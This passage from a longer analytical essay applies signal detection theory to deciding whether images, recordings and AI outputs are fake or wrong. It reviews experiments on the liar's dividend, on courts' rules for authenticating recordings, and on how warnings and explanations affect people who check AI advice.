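Before looking, the odds that the item is fake are *p* to 1 − *p*. After looking, they are those odds multiplied by the evidence ratio. Calling the item fake risks a false alarm, and calling it genuine risks a miss. "Fake" is the better answer when the probability of a fake times the cost of a miss is greater than the probability of a genuine item times the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the rule:

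evidence ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 5 per cent of items are fake, and rejecting a genuine item is as bad as accepting a fake, then judging an item fake is warranted only when the evidence ratio exceeds 95/5, or 19. This means the item's features must be more than 19 times as common among fakes as among genuine items.

When the two bell curves are equally wide, the best response criterion (c) is the natural logarithm of the required ratio divided by sensitivity (d′). People who judged everyday images without a lesson had a d′ of about 1.28. For a required ratio of 19, whose natural logarithm is 2.94, their best c would be 2.94/1.28, or about 2.3. The table gives the best c for viewers with the same d′ in other situations.

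| Share of fakes | Cost of the errors | Evidence ratio needed | Best c | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 0 | 74% | 26% |
| 20% | Equal | 4 | 1.1 | 33% | 4% |
| 5% | Equal | 19 | 2.3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 5% | A miss is 100 times worse | 0.19 | −1.3 | 97% | 74% |

A c of 2.3 is so high that a viewer should almost never call an item fake on looks alone. Among 1,000 items with 50 fakes, this viewer would call about four items fake and be right about two or three of them. The viewer would make 49 errors in total, compared with 50 for somebody who accepted everything without looking.

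Participants in experiments are much more willing to say "fake". In Geissler and colleagues' first experiment, the group without a lesson had a cut-off (c) of about 0.35. If they applied it to those 1,000 items, they would catch 31 of the 50 fakes but reject 152 genuine items, so a cut-off like this can be far too strict for a news feed. It was too lenient for the experiment, where two-thirds of the images were fake and the best c was about −0.5. Researchers can't tell from the laboratory result alone which cut-off people use at home.

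The rule treats an item's looks as one overall impression, but some individual signs are much stronger evidence. A hand with six fingers is so rare in real photographs that it may well pass a ratio of 19 by itself. Better detection also changes the result. With a d′ of 2.1, about that of the volunteers in Kim and Kim's portrait test, the best viewer could reject over a third of the fakes while rejecting less than 1 per cent of the genuine items at the same base rate.

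A viewer can also decline to call an item fake without fully believing it. Suppose an item looks odd enough to have an evidence ratio of 5. With a base rate of 5 per cent, its chance of being fake rises to about 21 per cent. That is too low to justify rejecting the item, but high enough to justify looking for another source before sharing it. It would also be sensible for a viewer to rate the item slightly lower on a scale from 1 to 7.

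The last row of the table could describe an accounts clerk who gets a call in the boss's voice asking for an urgent transfer. "Calling it fake" here means ringing the boss back, which takes a minute or two, while sending money to a fraudster may cost a fortune. The clerk should therefore ring back after most genuine calls too. A railway controller with a picture of a broken bridge is in the opposite position and should act on the picture unless the evidence against it is overwhelming.

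Rini's argument implies that false alarms also harm people other than the viewer. If each real recording wrongly dismissed makes lying a little safer, viewers who consider only how mistakes affect themselves will dismiss recordings too readily.

When people have to decide what to believe, share or act on without being certain, these probabilities and the consequences of being wrong are what count. Some philosophers would still say that the probabilities miss the point, because people want to know what happened and not just to bet well. This is a real difficulty. Somebody who holds one of a million lottery tickets will almost certainly lose, yet it seems wrong to say that they know it before the draw. Matthews discusses this problem in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (2023). Duncan Pritchard could defend knowledge from videos by saying that sophisticated deepfakes are rare,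 but his theory of knowledge would then lose its plausible answer about the lottery.

### When a lesson reduces errors

The same reasoning shows when training is worth having. In Geissler and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw illustrated tips caught 13 percentage points more of the fakes and wrongly doubted 4 points more of the genuine images. The tips reduce the total number of errors only if

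0.13 × p > 0.04 × (1 − p)

The extra fakes caught outnumber the extra false alarms only when *p*, the share of items that are fake, is greater than 0.04/0.17, or about 23.5 per cent. Among 1,000 items with 50 fakes, the tips would help people catch six or seven more fakes but also lead them to wrongly doubt 38 more genuine items.

If 5 per cent of items are fake, the tips are still worthwhile as long as missing a fake is at least six times as bad as doubting a genuine item. That may be true of investment scams, but it is much less likely for holiday pictures.

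The four-point loss is uncertain, and whether the tips help depends heavily on its size. If the loss were 9.2 points, the largest in the confidence interval, the tips would reduce errors only if more than about 41 per cent of items were fake. The interval also includes a small gain, in which case the tips would reduce errors at every base rate. In the repeat experiment, acceptance of genuine images hardly fell, which puts the break-even point below 2 per cent, so the tips are useful almost anywhere if the repeat is closer to the truth.

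This uncertainty matters more when fakes are rare than when they make up half of what people see. If 95 per cent of items are genuine, a one-percentage-point change in the false-alarm rate affects 19 times as many items as the same change in the hit rate. A study meant to predict effects in a news feed would therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate most precisely, which would require far more genuine items than the five each person judged here.

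### How common fakes are

Estimates of the base rate of fakes vary widely. *What's the harm?* (October 2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. In the same month, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported that Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, thinks half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. Guay and colleagues' point that true news stories far outnumber false ones suggests a much lower figure for news alone.

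These claims can all be right because they concern different things. Fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful and might do harm. Suppose 100,000 posts include 400 that a fact-checker would check, and AI produced 100 of those. AI fakes would then be a quarter of the fact-checker's work but only one post in a thousand. Many of the other checked claims are also false or misleading, for reasons unrelated to AI, so they are not a sample of genuine content.

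Farid's estimate covers widely seen content, which is a small and unusual part of what people post, and it isn't limited to news. A video of an impossible animal rescue would count as fake, but believing it would not mislead viewers about public affairs. Studies of news diets leave out most such material, and they count false stories whether a person or an AI system wrote them. These studies may also be going out of date, since Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* describes a "step change" in the volume of AI misinformation that year.

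Whether the illustrated tips do more good than harm depends on which figure is used for the share of fakes. Full Fact's figure is close to the break-even point of 23.5 per cent, Farid's is well above it, and the share of false items in an ordinary news diet is probably far below it. But a person judging a particular picture needs a different base rate, the share of fakes among similar pictures from similar sources. That share might be high for shocking clips from new accounts just before an election, and close to zero for match photographs in a newspaper. A general warning that moves the cut-off equally for both is bound to be wrong about at least one.

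The harm from believing a fake also varies. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, analysed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026, which Britons had seen tens of millions of times in total. It rated 66 of them as having no or very little potential to cause specific consequences such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health, and the other 46 as having substantive potential. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that believing an AI fake often does little harm, while a large minority of fakes are dangerous. People would do better to be suspicious of items that prompt them to pay, take a medicine or get angry at somebody than of everything they see.

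Even a perfect detector of AI images would leave much of the problem unsolved. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) covers a June report in which Full Fact warns that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication. The threshold rule does not protect against a real photograph with a false caption.

### Base rates in experiments

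Most tests use at least as many fake items as genuine ones, so it matters whether people judge differently when fakes are rarer. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) tested this by showing each participant 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden as transcripts, audio clips, silent videos or videos with sound. For some participants 20 per cent of the speeches were fabricated, and for others 80 per cent. Participants did not know the share and got no feedback on their answers. The share had minimal influence on how well they told real speeches from fabricated ones.

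This is mildly reassuring about the tests, because it suggests that the mix of items has little effect on measured ability. Signal detection theory predicts this, because the number of fakes changes the best cut-off but not the distance between the bell curves. The result does not show that people choose a sensible cut-off, though. Participants got no feedback and weren't told the share of fakes, so they had little chance to learn that fakes were rare and adjust. Even the lower share of 20 per cent may be far above what people meet in ordinary news, so the experiment can't show how they would behave when only one item in a hundred is fake.

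If people do keep the same cut-off everywhere, the reliability of their verdicts depends heavily on how many of the videos they see are fake. In another of their experiments, Groh and colleagues found that participants correctly identified 72 per cent of deepfakes with computer-generated voices and 86 per cent of the matching real videos. At those rates, a person who calls a video fake is right 95 per cent of the time when 80 per cent of videos are fake, but only 56 per cent of the time when 20 per cent are. When 5 per cent are fake, nearly four out of five of the videos they call fake are genuine.

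## Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

When convincing fakes are common, somebody caught on a genuine recording has the new excuse that it is a deepfake. The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) called the benefit of this excuse the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. They thought most liars would need only to make that claim, though a few might also produce a fake of their own to contradict the accusation.

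Chesney and Citron also predicted that warnings would make matters worse. As people learn more about convincing fakes, false denials become more believable, so the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". This prediction holds only if awareness makes people more likely to doubt genuine recordings and that doubt helps whoever denies them. The experiment with Mitt Romney's debate clip showed that a warning can create the doubt. To test whether the doubt helps liars, researchers would have to warn only some people, then show everyone the same false denial. The main experiments on denials did not vary warnings, so they test the prediction only indirectly.

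### Two ways to deny a recording

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes two strategies for a false denial, one of which is to create uncertainty about the facts. In 2017, after photographs showed police violence in Catalonia, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. A statement like this works by reminding people that fakes exist, so it doesn't have to prove anything about a particular picture. A general warning gives the same reminder, so education about deepfakes should make this strategy more effective.

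The other strategy is to rally supporters against an alleged smear. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, accused his opponents of releasing "phony, engineered tapes" of him insulting women and Black people, although experts had confirmed the recordings were real. Supporters who distrust the accused opponents can accept such a claim without having any opinion about what AI can do.

Schiff and colleagues expected uncertainty to work best on independents and rallying to work best on supporters of the politician's own party.

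### What denials gained in American experiments

Between February 2021 and November 2022, Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others saw a denial, written by the researchers, that either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed opponents. Participants then said how far they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

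Two of the experiments compared written reports with video of the same remarks. The table shows how much each denial raised support, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| Experiment | How people learned of the scandal | Denial creating uncertainty | Denial blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | No significant change | No significant change |
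| November 2022 | Text | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | No significant change | +0.14 |

Denying written reports helped politicians enough to matter. In February 2021, 44 per cent of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among people who also read a denial, 32 to 34 per cent said this.

The two strategies had much the same effect. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party, but also by 0.17 among people from the opposing party. Independents responded no more to uncertainty than the politician's own side did. In the last experiment, which used only written reports, 44 per cent of people who saw no response believed that the politician had really made the remark, compared with 36 per cent of those who saw a denial that appealed to uncertainty and 35 per cent of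 those who saw one that blamed opponents.

Three earlier experiments found no significant effect on belief. Schiff and colleagues think their original question may have been unclear, because people who agreed that "the story" was true could have meant either the scandal or the politician's version of it. They also think a denial could raise support without changing belief, for instance by making a politician look willing to stand up to the media.

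Politicians who deny a scandal may gain little by also mentioning misinformation. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues gave 2,996 people a written scandal followed by an apology, a flat denial or a denial that appealed to uncertainty. The appeal to uncertainty won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It won only 0.06 more than the flat denial, a difference that chance could easily explain. Schiff and colleagues point out that awareness of misinformation might have made flat denials more effective too, but they could not test this with their data.

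The written reports were also weak evidence. Schiff and colleagues removed most signs of where the reports came from, so that reactions to a particular news outlet would not affect the results. Readers therefore had to weigh an almost anonymous account against the politician's word, and it was reasonable for them to believe the account a little less after a denial. A denial might have had less effect on their belief in a report from a newspaper they trusted.

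Some results are reassuring. When a fact-check followed the appeal to uncertainty, the politician's gain fell to almost nothing, though it was only 0.08 in that experiment to begin with. A single denial also didn't lower trust in the media compared with no response, but only 23 to 33 per cent of participants trusted the media in the first place.

### What the video results mean for the prediction

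Chesney and Citron worried about recordings, but the denials worked best against written reports, which people could always invent without AI. Appealing to uncertainty had no detectable effect on people who had watched the video, even though awareness of deepfakes should help that strategy most.

The change between the two experiments doesn't fit the prediction well either. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent in February 2021 to 8 per cent in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggest that this may be why one denial of video evidence worked in the later experiment. But that denial blamed opponents, and appealing to uncertainty still failed. Their other suggestion, that party loyalties were running high just after the 2022 elections, seems more likely. The experiments also recruited people through different survey companies, which may explain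 the change instead.

Still, the video results are not strong evidence against the prediction. The politicians who denied a video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is harder to believe than a claim that a written story is false. The data are also four to almost six years old. Few people could make a convincing fake video in 2021 or 2022, so a denial that failed then might succeed now.

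A newer paper, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany each watched one of two genuine clips of American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. They learned that the politician had allegedly been drunk, then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7, and whether they thought the video was technically manipulated from 1 ("not manipulated") through 4 ("undecided") to 7 ("manipulated").

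| Politician and response | Leadership ability | Video seems manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Republican, apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Texas Republican, deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Connecticut Democrat, apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |
| Connecticut Democrat, deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |

Politicians who claimed the video was a deepfake were rated about one standard deviation higher on leadership than those who apologised (calculated from the published effects). That is roughly ten times the advantage Schiff and colleagues found with written scandals. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the choice of scandal, because admitting to being drunk at work makes a person look unfit to lead. Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw the video without a response, so they can't tell how far the deepfake claim helped the politicians and how far the apology hurt them.

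The claim did make people doubt the video, and any effect of apologising on leadership ratings can't explain that doubt. But the doubt seems to account for only about a sixth of the politicians' advantage in leadership ratings, according to Grohmann and colleagues' statistical model. Even this estimate is uncertain, because people who already thought well of a politician may have been more willing to believe that the video was fake.

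The clips were also unusually easy to doubt. The participants, most of them students, had no reason to know the politicians, and slurred speech is simple to fake by slowing a video down. People who read the Texas politician's apology were undecided on average about whether the video was manipulated, although the politician had just accepted that it was real. By contrast, Grohmann and colleagues note that participants found half of the videos in the American experiments somewhat familiar, which may have made them less likely to believe denials of those videos.

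Both teams collected their data before people could make realistic video with sound from a typed description. The most recent evidence on doubt concerns voices. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on genuine recordings and the output of 138 speech systems. Listeners correctly identified 64.1 per cent of the genuine recordings, compared with 72.7 per cent in a study from 2021, while accuracy on fakes was about the same in both studies.

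The share of genuine voices that listeners called fake therefore rose from about 27 to 36 per cent. If synthetic voices have become more realistic, listeners could keep catching the same share of them only by becoming readier to call any voice fake. Chesney and Citron expected this kind of doubt. However, comparing different listeners in different years can't show whether warnings caused it. Müller and Choong also did not test whether such doubt helps people who deny genuine recordings.

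### A genuine speech that somebody else calls fake

People can also gain by calling a recording of an opponent fake. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023), 788 Dutch adults watched a real video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, speaking about the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. Some then read an invented fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake made by "the climate lobby" to hide the truth.

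In a pilot test with 108 people, both versions of the fact-check made the video less credible. It scored 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check, 3.84 after being accused of inaccuracy and 3.78 after being accused of being a deepfake. People found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, yet it lowered the video's credibility about as much. Perhaps an accusation can make people uneasy about a video even if they don't fully accept the accusation.

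The damage did not extend to support for the Green Deal, which was about the same with and without the accusations. This makes sense, because people can support a climate policy whether or not a politician gave a particular speech. In the Romney experiment, the warning did change what people believed about the politician's record, but there the recording was the evidence for that belief.

Hameleers and Marquart also report that the loss of credibility lasted for three days, but some of this apparent lasting effect may have been a difference between the groups from the start. Three of the five groups had seen only the video when they first rated it, so their ratings should have been alike. Two of the three nevertheless differed by more than chance would easily explain, and after three days the researchers compared the people who had seen an accusation with the group that had given the higher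 of those two ratings.

The accusation did the most harm among people who thought climate change was urgent, at least in the first round of ratings. Hameleers and Marquart had expected the reverse, since people who don't care about climate change should be more willing to dismiss a speech about it. They suggest that those who cared were more interested in getting the facts right, so they took a correction more seriously. A false fact-check may therefore do the most damage to a speaker's standing with his own side, who would be hard to persuade with an openly partisan attack.

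### Denials outside the laboratory

False claims of fakery have had very mixed results in real disputes. Tesla's lawyers made one in a case about the death of Walter Huang, an engineer whose Tesla crashed in 2018 while using the company's Autopilot system. His family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements on what Autopilot could do. Tesla replied that Musk could not remember the details and that he, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes.

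Tesla did not show that any of the recordings was fake. In April 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker of the Santa Clara County Superior Court called Tesla's argument "deeply troubling" in a tentative ruling, because it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid responsibility for it. She provisionally ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours. Tesla settled the case a year later, so no jury heard it.

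Police and prosecutors in Pennsylvania made this mistake in March 2021, when they accused a woman of harassing girls in her daughter's cheerleading squad, partly by sending deepfakes, including a video of one girl vaping. News organisations around the world presented the case as a warning about what the technology now allowed ordinary people to do, although nobody had shown that the video was fake. Two months later, prosecutors admitted that they could not prove it was and stopped relying on that claim, but they continued the harassment case over the anonymous messages.

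Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, describes a 2023 case in Sudan. Somebody leaked a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others making damaging remarks about the 2018 revolution and other political leaders. Ardol said that AI had produced it, but investigations found that it was authentic. Of 105 replies to Ardol, chosen mainly from those with the most likes, 91.4 per cent rejected his claim and 1.9 per cent accepted it.

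Many replies argued that AI could not have produced the recording's overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. That was a sensible argument in 2023, but it weakens as speech systems improve. Others said that Ardol had a bad reputation. Popular replies are a poor sample of public opinion, especially about a politician many people already disliked, so Mohamed's figures can't show how many people believed Ardol without saying so.

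Claims that videos of Hemedti, the leader of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, were fake were much more successful. Soon after war broke out in 2023, supporters of the opposing army said that he was dead and that later videos of him were AI-generated or showed a double or even a robot. Detection tools did not support the claim that the videos were AI-generated. In a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, only 52.6 per cent of the 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing that he was dead thought it was real. The rest doubted it or were unsure.

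Mohamed attributes both outcomes to what people wanted to believe. Many Sudanese disliked Ardol and were glad to see him exposed, while some hoped that Hemedti's death would punish him or end the war. This is plausible, though the rumour about Hemedti also had more time to spread, and well-known politicians supported it. The rumour spread even though Mohamed found that AI-generated disinformation was still uncommon on Sudanese social media.

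According to the Wikipedia article *Liar's dividend*, people wrongly identified real videos as AI-generated during the 2026 Iran war, including one from Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The article cites a New York Times report of 17 March that he had posted a "proof of life" video as AI made people doubt what was real. Schiff and colleagues write that in Gabon, several years earlier, a claim that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped to provoke a failed coup.

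Videos meant to prove that a leader is alive or well are easier to doubt than most. A government that has lost its leader has a strong reason to fake such a video, and a short clip of a person talking to a camera is among the easiest things to fake. It is therefore reasonable to have some doubt at first, but not to also reject independent evidence, such as a public appearance in front of journalists.

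Doubts about the recordings of Hemedti and Netanyahu harmed the men themselves. The term "liar's dividend" fits these cases badly, because some of the people who spread the doubts may have sincerely believed them. But sincere doubt may be the greater risk of warning people about AI fakes. A politician who denies a recording has an obvious motive, so listeners have reason to suspect the denial, while friends who share their doubts have no such obvious motive.

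### How courts decide whether a recording is real

Courts have an advantage over social media users because somebody has to explain where a recording came from. In US federal courts, the side that offers a recording must present evidence that it is genuine. The threshold under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is low, because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could conclude from that evidence that the recording is what that side says it is. The evidence can come from a witness who was present, somebody who recognises the voice, or somebody who can explain how a security camera stored the file. A signed record of origin could also help.

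The opposing side may still tell the jury that the recording is fake, and the jury decides what to believe. Guy Reffitt's lawyer raised the possibility of deepfakes in 2022, when Reffitt became the first person to stand trial over the attack on the US Capitol. The jury convicted him on every count. It had also heard from witnesses, including his son, so the verdict is little guide to how the same argument would fare if a video were the only evidence.

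The committee that advises the federal courts on evidence rules has considered two changes. One, proposed Rule 707, covers AI output that a party openly presents as such, for example a computer's analysis of a crash. If no expert presents the output, it would have to meet the same standard of reliability as an expert's testimony. The committee took public comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. The rule would not settle disputes over whether a supposedly ordinary recording is a deepfake.

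A draft addition to Rule 901 does deal with such arguments. A party who calls a recording an AI fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. The side offering the recording would then have to show that it was more likely than not genuine, a higher threshold than the present one. In 2025 the committee decided to hold the draft in reserve in case deepfakes became a serious problem in court. Federal rules take years to adopt, and even Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027. As of late 2026, federal judges therefore still decide these disputes under the existing Rule 901.

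The draft would make it harder to benefit from a bare claim like Tesla's, because pointing out that deepfakes exist would not be enough. Its weakness is that someone framed with a good fake might have to pay a forensic expert to produce the required evidence. Someone with a genuine recording might have to do the same once the higher threshold applied, and wealthy parties on either side could afford this more easily.

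None of this controls how jurors react once they see a recording. If a judge or lawyer tells them about deepfakes without evidence that the recording is one, that is a general warning, which Ternovski and colleagues' results suggest could make them doubt genuine video. But participants in that experiment watched a clip alone, and nobody told them where it came from. Jurors hear witnesses under cross-examination and discuss the evidence together, which might reduce the effect of a warning or let one doubtful juror influence the rest. None of the experiments by Ternovski, Schiff, Grohmann and Hameleers and their colleagues used a mock trial, so they can't settle this. A direct test would show mock jurors a genuine recording, warn only some of them about deepfakes, and vary whether a witness confirmed where the recording came from.

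Even a small effect could matter in a criminal trial. In the earlier example of the mayor and the bribe, a viewer who knew that fakes were easy to make was 69 per cent sure of guilt. That would still be enough in most civil cases, where the jury decides which side is more likely to be right, but not to convict the mayor of a crime, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

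## People who check the outputs of AI systems

Many people now check an AI system's work before anybody acts on it. A radiologist may confirm the AI's reading of a scan, and an editor may check an AI-written summary. These human overseers have to accept, correct or reject every output. Warning them that the AI makes mistakes raises the same question as warning the public about deepfakes. The overseers may catch more errors, or they may only reject more good work.

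Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study how well people check AI outputs. Here the signal is a bad output, so a hit is rejecting a bad output and a false alarm is rejecting a sound one. As with fakes, a higher d′ means better judgement and a lower c means more readiness to reject.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

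*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In signal detection terms, the first is a miss and the second is a false alarm. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the design of an AI tool can change how much evidence its users demand, and so which errors they make, even when their overall accuracy stays the same.

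Over-reliance on AI can be severe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

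AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. Those with access to AI advice almost never declined, although the advice was usually wrong. When no money was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some of them must have abandoned correct answers because of the advice. Paying people for accuracy reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

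Other research finds that people rely on AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, judging headlines and detecting deepfakes. In cases where people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

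These people rejected 80 per cent of the wrong advice and 66 per cent of the right advice. That gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about −0.6, so they had little ability to tell good advice from bad and leaned strongly towards rejecting it. If they had always accepted the AI's advice when they disagreed with it, they would have been right about 62 per cent of the time, but their actual choices were right only about half the time.

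These results probably differ in large part because of when people saw the advice. People who have already reached their own answer tend to defend it, and Berger and colleagues' figures cover only those whose answer conflicted with the AI's. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A warning might therefore help overseers who see the AI's answer first and harm those who already trust themselves too much.

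### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

AI companies commonly put a short notice on their chatbots that the answers may be wrong. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested how such a notice affects people's judgement of hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. They asked 419 Americans to rate the accuracy of 18 ChatGPT answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Six answers were correct, six contained subtle falsehoods and six contained obvious ones. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

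The warning lowered the average rating from 3.29 to 3.13 for subtle falsehoods and from 2.56 to 2.30 for obvious ones. Correct answers averaged 3.98 without the warning and 4.00 with it. Average ratings are an imperfect measure of discernment, as Higham and colleagues argued, but if the warning had only made people more suspicious, the ratings of correct answers should have fallen too. Even with the warning, people rated only 32 per cent of the subtle falsehoods as inaccurate.

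Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found a similar pattern in a simulated medical task. Participants decided whether a patient had an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture of a tissue sample. An AI system recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on the ten samples with one particular 60-to-40 mix of colours and right on the ten with the opposite mix, which should have been about equally hard.

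In the first experiment, some of the 175 students learned beforehand that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the second, with 198 people recruited online, the warned group was told only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table compares these groups with people who had no warning. Its d′ and c values are rough because they are calculated from group averages.

| | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected, opposite mix | d′ | c |
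|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no warning | 71% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| First experiment, "20% wrong" | 87% | 7% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Second experiment, no warning | 70% | 6% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Second experiment, general warning | 83% | 6% | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Both warnings made people reject more bad advice but not much more good advice. The evidence from the first experiment is weaker, because the warned and unwarned groups differed clearly only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. Telling people that 80 per cent of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information, seemed to help less. Students told this rejected 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations, but they did not differ reliably from either of the other groups.

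These results look better than those for general warnings about deepfakes, probably because participants could do the task themselves. Anybody who looked carefully could see which colour was more common, so the warning only had to make them look instead of copying the AI's answer. In a third experiment, people who worked without the AI made fewer errors than people who had both the AI and the warning, so ignoring the AI worked best for the samples it got wrong.

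Knowing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to stop people from following its wrong recommendations. In the first experiment, students who got no warning followed wrong recommendations more often than anyone else, even though they estimated afterwards that 22 per cent of the recommendations had been wrong, close to the true figure of 17 per cent. A warning at the start may work partly by getting people to look before they fall into the habit of agreeing.

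Warnings may help less when people can't easily check the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, medical students were as likely to take ChatGPT's diagnostic advice with a warning that it can make mistakes as without one. A difficult diagnosis is much harder for a student to check than a picture of coloured cells. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving the same warning for outputs that are easy to check and outputs that are hard to check.

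### Showing overseers more

If a general warning gives overseers too little information, one remedy is to show them how the AI reached its answer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced. Each person saw 16 advertisements, each with photographs, technical details and an AI recommendation. The recommendations were right 75 per cent of the time. Some people also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the details alone, some saw a written explanation, and some saw both.

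People who saw only the recommendations rejected 44 per cent of the wrong ones and 32 per cent of the right ones. Those who saw everything rejected 35 per cent of the wrong ones and 23 per cent of the right ones. On these averages, d′ was about 0.3 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, while c was about 0.3 in the first and 0.6 in the second, so the extra information mainly made people more trusting.

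This raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent, because most of the recommendations were right. But accepting every recommendation would have made 75 per cent of decisions correct, so the overseers made the results worse. A warning that made them more likely to reject recommendations would probably have lowered the share further.

People trusted the AI more when its two separate assessments agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the advertisements so that agreement was unrelated to whether the recommendation was right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a similar pattern in teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. The teams abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7 per cent of the time overall, but more than 10 per cent of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

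Explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people evaluated tutoring with the help of AI suggestions. Adding the AI's written reasoning made them follow more of the wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. An explanation may only make an answer seem more complete, without making it easier to check as a source does. Blanchard and colleagues report that links to sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

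The most useful information may be where a particular system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Cabrera and colleagues in which this information helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three tasks. For example, a radiologist who knows that a system often misreads dense tissue can concentrate on those scans and trust the rest. This is closer to a lesson than a warning, and lessons can work. The intelligence analysts became better at telling real images from AI-generated ones after a lesson, with no clear change in response bias (c).

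Another approach is to prompt people to think before they accept an output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that asked people to question an AI's plan for a writing task, for example by considering its assumptions. People given no prompt were the most likely to make corrections to plans that contained no errors, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. The results therefore show no sign that the prompts caused needless doubt.

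### Why people miss rare errors

The AI was wrong on 17 per cent of the trials in Vicente and Matute's first experiment, 25 per cent of those in the used-car experiment, and 30 per cent of the last 40 mammograms. A system that a hospital or bank has chosen to use may make far fewer mistakes, and people tend to miss things they rarely see (the low-prevalence effect).

In a 2005 experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects. People missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments suggested that this happens because, when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner.

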